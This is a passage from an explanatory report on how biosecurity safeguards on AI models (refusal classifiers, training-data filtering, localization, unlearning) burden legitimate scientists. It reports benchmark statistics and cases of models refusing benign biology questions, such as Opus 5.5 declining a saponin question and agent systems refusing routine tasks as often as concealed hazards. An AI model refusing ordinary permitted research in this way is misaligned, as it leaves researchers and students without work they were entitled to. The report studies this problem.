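A model's *refuse* score is the share of prompts in the first two tiers that it declines. Its *permit* score is the share of Related Biology prompts that it answers. Ten of the 24 themes in Related Biology are deliberately close to the dangerous topics. They cover basic or widely known facts about subjects such as bioweapons, so a model that refuses prompts because they contain alarming words will do badly on them.

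The researchers sent each prompt ten times as a single message, without jailbreaks. Three smaller models then voted on whether each reply contained the substance the prompt asked for. An answer with a warning attached counts as an answer, while a vague or generic reply counts as a refusal, so the bare outlines that safe-completion training encourages would often count as refusals even though they give the user something.

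The table shows seven of the models on their first run, in spring 2026.

| Model | Hazardous prompts refused | Benign prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.5% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 86% to 89% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 95% to 98% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 98% or more |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.6% | 98% or more |

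Most of the 52 models answered more than 98% of the benign prompts, so needless refusal was mainly a problem with Anthropic's most heavily safeguarded models. Those models also refused the most hazardous prompts. Their mistakes were concentrated in themes close to the boundary between benign and hazardous, and they refused conceptual questions more often than other developers' models did.

Stricter safeguards don't always hinder legitimate users this much. When the researchers tested Gemini 3.1 Pro again in July, its refuse score had risen from 45.5% to 73.5%, while its permit score had moved by no more than about two points. Google had apparently added a separate layer of blocking around the model, which stopped many more hazardous requests with almost no effect on honest users. Raising the refuse score from 73.5% to 95% may be harder, because the hazardous prompts that still get through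 may be the ones most like benign prompts.

The permit score is a poor guide to what any particular user will experience. It overstates the problem for an ordinary student, whose questions are rarely as close to the boundary as these prompts. For a virologist it understates the problem, because the benchmark counts refusing a dual-use question as correct. Refusal is right for an anonymous member of the public, and Marshall and colleagues want verified scientists to have such answers. But until a scientist is verified, the benchmark counts the refusals that hurt their work most as successes.

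### Changes after release

SecureBio now repeats the test regularly. Its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 answered 37.3% of the benign prompts on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November. It refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts on both dates. Anthropic had therefore removed many wrongful refusals in a week without letting through noticeably more of the hazardous prompts.

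Even after this improvement, Opus 5.5 answered a smaller share of the benign prompts than any of the 52 models in the original study. Anthropic released it with safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1, while many earlier Claude models had much lighter ones.

xAI's Grok 4.7 moved in the other direction. Its refuse score fell from 88.5% in early October to about 80% a month later, while its permit score stayed between 97% and 99%. SecureBio traced the changes in both models to blocks imposed by the system around each model, which a developer can adjust without retraining.

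Opus 5.5 now answers about 4 of the 398 hazardous prompts and declines about 62 of the 144 benign ones. Grok 4.7 answers about 80 of the hazardous prompts and declines between one and four of the benign ones. Which is preferable depends on how much those 80 answers would help an attacker. The benchmark doesn't measure that, because it records only whether a model supplied the substance of an answer, not whether the answer was right or usable.

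### Refusals when the hazard is hidden

BioTIER doesn't test long conversations or requests that someone has reworded to get past the safeguards. A related benchmark, described in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to disguised misuse. It gives AI agents 61 routine research tasks and 46 tasks that conceal a biosecurity hazard. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* reports that the 16 combinations of model and agent software refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the concealed hazards. Many refused the routine tasks at least as often as the concealed hazards.

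Those systems hindered honest researchers while giving little protection against disguised misuse. However, the ranges are wide, and the routine tasks weren't harmless versions of the hazardous ones, so some of the gap could come from differences in subject matter.

Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) built *RefusalBench* from 47 sets of three prompts in which the framing of the task stays the same and only the biological risk changes. They argue that overall refusal rates rank models wrongly. Suppose a test has 100 harmless and 100 hazardous prompts. A model that refuses 50 hazardous prompts and no harmless ones has the same 25% refusal rate as a model that refuses 50 harmless prompts and no hazardous ones, although the first is far safer and more useful.

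### Reports from working scientists

Benchmarks show how often refusals happen, but they don't show what the refusals do to somebody's work. The evidence on that is thinner.

The best-documented case is a small comparison in *Asking open models about molecular biology* (bede.im, 2026), by the researchers Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick. Quick, a molecular biologist, wanted to know how saponin, a soap-like plant compound, breaks open human cells in patient samples. In clinical metagenomics, laboratories use saponin to remove human DNA so that they can sequence the remaining microbes. Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds to research the question. Opus 5 and four open-weight models answered it.

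Quick graded the answers. Opus 5 scored 75%, and the open-weight models scored between 60% and 85%, depending on the model and how much reasoning it did. One of the two best answers, from DeepSeek V4 Pro, cost five cents. This is good evidence that Opus 5.5 refused a legitimate question and that the researchers could easily get an answer elsewhere. Because the test used one question and one grader, who also wrote the question, it is weak evidence about which models are better at biology.

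Constantinides also complains that the refusals are erratic. He says that in the same week, an earlier Opus refused to explain what a *k-mer* is (a stretch of DNA of a fixed length, a concept taught early in genomics courses) and freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. This inconsistency is a separate problem, because researchers can't plan a long project around a tool that may stop halfway through.

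A potentially more serious case has much weaker support. Digital Trends, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, says in a single sentence that Claude's restrictions reportedly interfered with researchers at the CDC, the US public health agency, who were working with information about a pathogen during a hantavirus outbreak. It doesn't specify which model the researchers used, what they asked or whether the refusals delayed anything important. If the account is right, a verification programme should be able to approve users like these quickly.

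Anthropic expected the classifiers on Opus 5 to intervene about 85% less often than those on Fable 5. Outsiders can't check this launch forecast. It also combines correct and mistaken interventions, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the change would prevent. Part of the expected drop reflected Opus 5's weaker exploit skills. When Anthropic released the more capable Opus 5.5, it brought back heavier safeguards, and Quick's question was refused. If developers keep doing this, false alarms will tend to return with each stronger model.

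Refusals are harder to justify because attackers can switch to another model, as Quick did. In the July study, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of BioTIER's 398 hazardous prompts. However, a weaker model's answers may be wrong in ways that a novice wouldn't notice.

### Why most blocked users are innocent

Even an accurate classifier blocks mostly honest people if attackers are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose a million people each ask a service one biology question, and 100 of them are attackers. If the classifier blocks 99% of the attackers and wrongly blocks 1% of everyone else, it blocks 99 attackers and 9,999 honest people.

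- It blocks 99 of the 100 attackers.
- It also blocks 1% of the other 999,900 people, which is 9,999.

Of the 10,098 people who see a refusal, 99% are innocent. The general formula is:

innocent share of blocked users = f(1 − m) / ( f(1 − m) + d·m )

Here *m* is the share of users who are attackers, *d* is the share of attackers that the classifier blocks, and *f* is the share of honest users that it blocks. Because *m* is tiny, *f* has to be tiny too before the innocent share falls much:

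| Honest users blocked (*f*) | Innocent people blocked | Attackers blocked | Innocent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 99 | 99% |
| 0.1% | about 1,000 | 99 | 91% |
| 0.01% | about 100 | 99 | 50% |

For half of blocked users to be guilty, the developer would have to cut false alarms to one in 10,000 honest users, but the safety margin tends to increase false alarms.

The classifier may still be worth using, depending on the harm it prevents. In the first row, the service refuses about 101 honest people for every attacker it stops. That may be worthwhile if the attacker could otherwise have started an epidemic and the honest users lost ten minutes each, but not if the attacker was planning a minor fraud. A refusal is weak evidence that someone is an attacker, so if the service banned people after one block, almost everyone it banned would be honest.

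Disguise makes the tradeoff much worse. If the attackers split up their projects so well that their requests look just like honest ones, the classifier blocks them at the same 1% rate as everyone else, so it stops one attacker and still refuses 9,999 honest people.

### What filtering takes from neighbouring subjects

Data filtering also wrongly flags some harmless documents. O'Brien and colleagues' strong filter removed about 34.5 million of the roughly 410 million documents in the main stage of training.

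In testing, fewer than half of the documents the keyword list flagged were relevant, even though relevant documents made up more than a third of the test set. Relevant documents must be far rarer on the open web, so by the same arithmetic as for blocked users, the great majority of the 34.5 million documents were probably harmless.

The team also trained a model with a more selective filter, whose second-stage classifier discarded only documents it scored at 0.5 or higher. That filter removed 0.94% of documents in the main stage, about a ninth as many as the broader filter. It keeps more ordinary biology in the training data but raises the risk that hazardous text gets through.

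To test whether filtering harmed benign biology knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used the high-school and college biology questions from MMLU. They left out the exam's virology and medical genetics questions because these overlap heavily with the hazardous material. They describe the effects of filtering on general abilities as minor, but they claim no net loss only for abilities outside biology, which is less assurance than a biology student would want. Excluding virology is reasonable in a test of unrelated knowledge, but it means the test doesn't cover the honest users who stand to lose the most.

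The average scores reported earlier also hide some variation. On MMLU as a whole, the strongly filtered model scored 43.2%, against 44.9% for the unfiltered one. The weakly filtered model had a higher average than the unfiltered one mainly because it scored seven points higher on a test of predicting the last word of a passage, a gain that does not help someone who wanted the missing biology.

The researchers warn that removing so much text could change a model's behaviour in ways that standard tests don't detect. They think better filters would reduce the problem, and the advantage that Rathi and Radford found for token filtering supports this. But that advantage appeared in how well the models predicted biology papers, not in their answers to multiple-choice questions about the subjects Rathi and Radford wanted to keep, so a user might not notice it.

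Removing one subject from a model's training data can weaken the model in related subjects. When Shilov and colleagues removed only the biology articles from Wikipedia training data, the model also became worse at predicting articles on medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment, even though they had kept all of those articles. They had expected this, because biology articles teach a model much about chemistry and medicine. Some of the loss would therefore remain even if every article were labelled correctly.

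### What localization and unlearning cost

Localization's main drawback is that it requires extra training, about 5% more in the Wikipedia experiment. This affects all the developer's customers, whether or not they ever ask about biology, because the developer either spends more on training or releases a slightly worse model.

The penalty was larger in the experiment with English and Spanish children's stories, where the localized model ended up roughly as good at English as a model trained on filtered data had been after 80% of its training. Shilov and colleagues argue that localization still did better than filtering, because it removed more Spanish for any given level of English. Both experiments used tiny models, so the penalty for a commercial model is unknown. Five per cent of the cost of a frontier training run would be a large sum.

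Unlearning needs little computation, but how much it damages a model depends heavily on the method, as the contrast between RMU and SCRUB showed. Methods designed to resist retraining can be especially damaging. O'Brien and colleagues chose not to test one such method, TAR, partly because earlier studies had found that it made models less fluent and damaged unrelated abilities.

A small average loss can also include large losses in a few subjects. If MMLU's 57 subjects count equally, a one-point fall in the average could mean that every subject's score fell by one point, or that two scores fell by more than 28 points each and the rest stayed the same. For a model that has unlearned hazardous biology, the second pattern is more worrying because the two subjects would probably be the ones closest to the removed material. If a developer reports only the average, biologists cannot tell which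 happened.

### Who pays, and whether they can tell

The costs fall on overlapping groups of people, but they look very different to the user.

| Method | Who pays | What the user notices | How the developer can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | People whose questions come near a blocked topic | A refusal, or a switch to a weaker model | Adjust the classifier, sometimes within days |
| Data filtering | Specialists in the removed subject and, less severely, in its neighbours | A thin or wrong answer | Train the model again |
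| Localization | The same specialists, plus all users through the cost of training | A thin or wrong answer | Bring back the complete copy |
| Unlearning | The same specialists, and sometimes all users through side effects | A wrong or garbled answer | Go back to the earlier copy |

Specialists in a field like clinical metagenomics are likely to lose something under either strategy. Opus 5.5 refused Quick's question about the field, and "metagenomic next-generation sequencing" is on the keyword list that O'Brien and colleagues used. A model trained with their strong filter wouldn't refuse the question, but its training data would include less about the subject.

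Researchers who get a refusal at least know that they need to look elsewhere. A filtered model may instead answer badly, as the models that Rathi and Radford trained did on health questions. An expert would spot the mistakes, but a student might not. Developers can reduce this danger by training the model to refuse, but users then get refusals, as they would with a classifier, and may get them on harmless questions too.

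Visibility also affects who can hold a developer to account. SecureBio could detect the changes in Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 from outside by sending the same prompts every few weeks. That method can't measure how much a filter harms legitimate research. An outsider who finds that a model is weak at immunology can't tell whether overly broad filtering of the training data is the cause. To find out, they would need an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data. O'Brien and colleagues published both kinds of model, but a company that sells a filtered model has little reason to train an unfiltered version, let alone release it.

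In the invented example, suppose that 2% of the 999,900 honest users need knowledge that the developer has removed. About 20,000 of them then get a worse answer, twice as many as the classifier refused. But if all 100 attackers need the same knowledge, removal hinders all of them, even if they reword their requests. The classifier stopped 99 careless attackers but only one of the well-disguised ones. This result depends on the attackers needing something the developer has removed. If they need only ordinary skills, removal hinders none of them and still gives about 20,000 honest users worse answers.

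Classifiers are the easiest of these safeguards to correct, as Opus 5.5's 19-point gain in one week shows. A filtering mistake lasts until the next training run. Even the small models that O'Brien and colleagues trained took about five days each on 128 high-end chips, and a frontier model needs far more computation. Localization and unlearning are easier to reverse if the developer has kept a copy of the model from before the deletion. The developer could also give that copy to a verified laboratory, which would spare the specialists most of the loss.

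A laboratory that uses an open-weight model can correct a mistake without the developer's permission by training the missing subject back in with its own papers. But a filter is as hard for a legitimate researcher to reverse as for an attacker. If an attacker needs 10,000 steps of retraining, a vaccine laboratory will need about as many. The laboratory may also end up with a worse model than it would have had without the filter, since Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that adding a subject after training can work less well than including it from the start.
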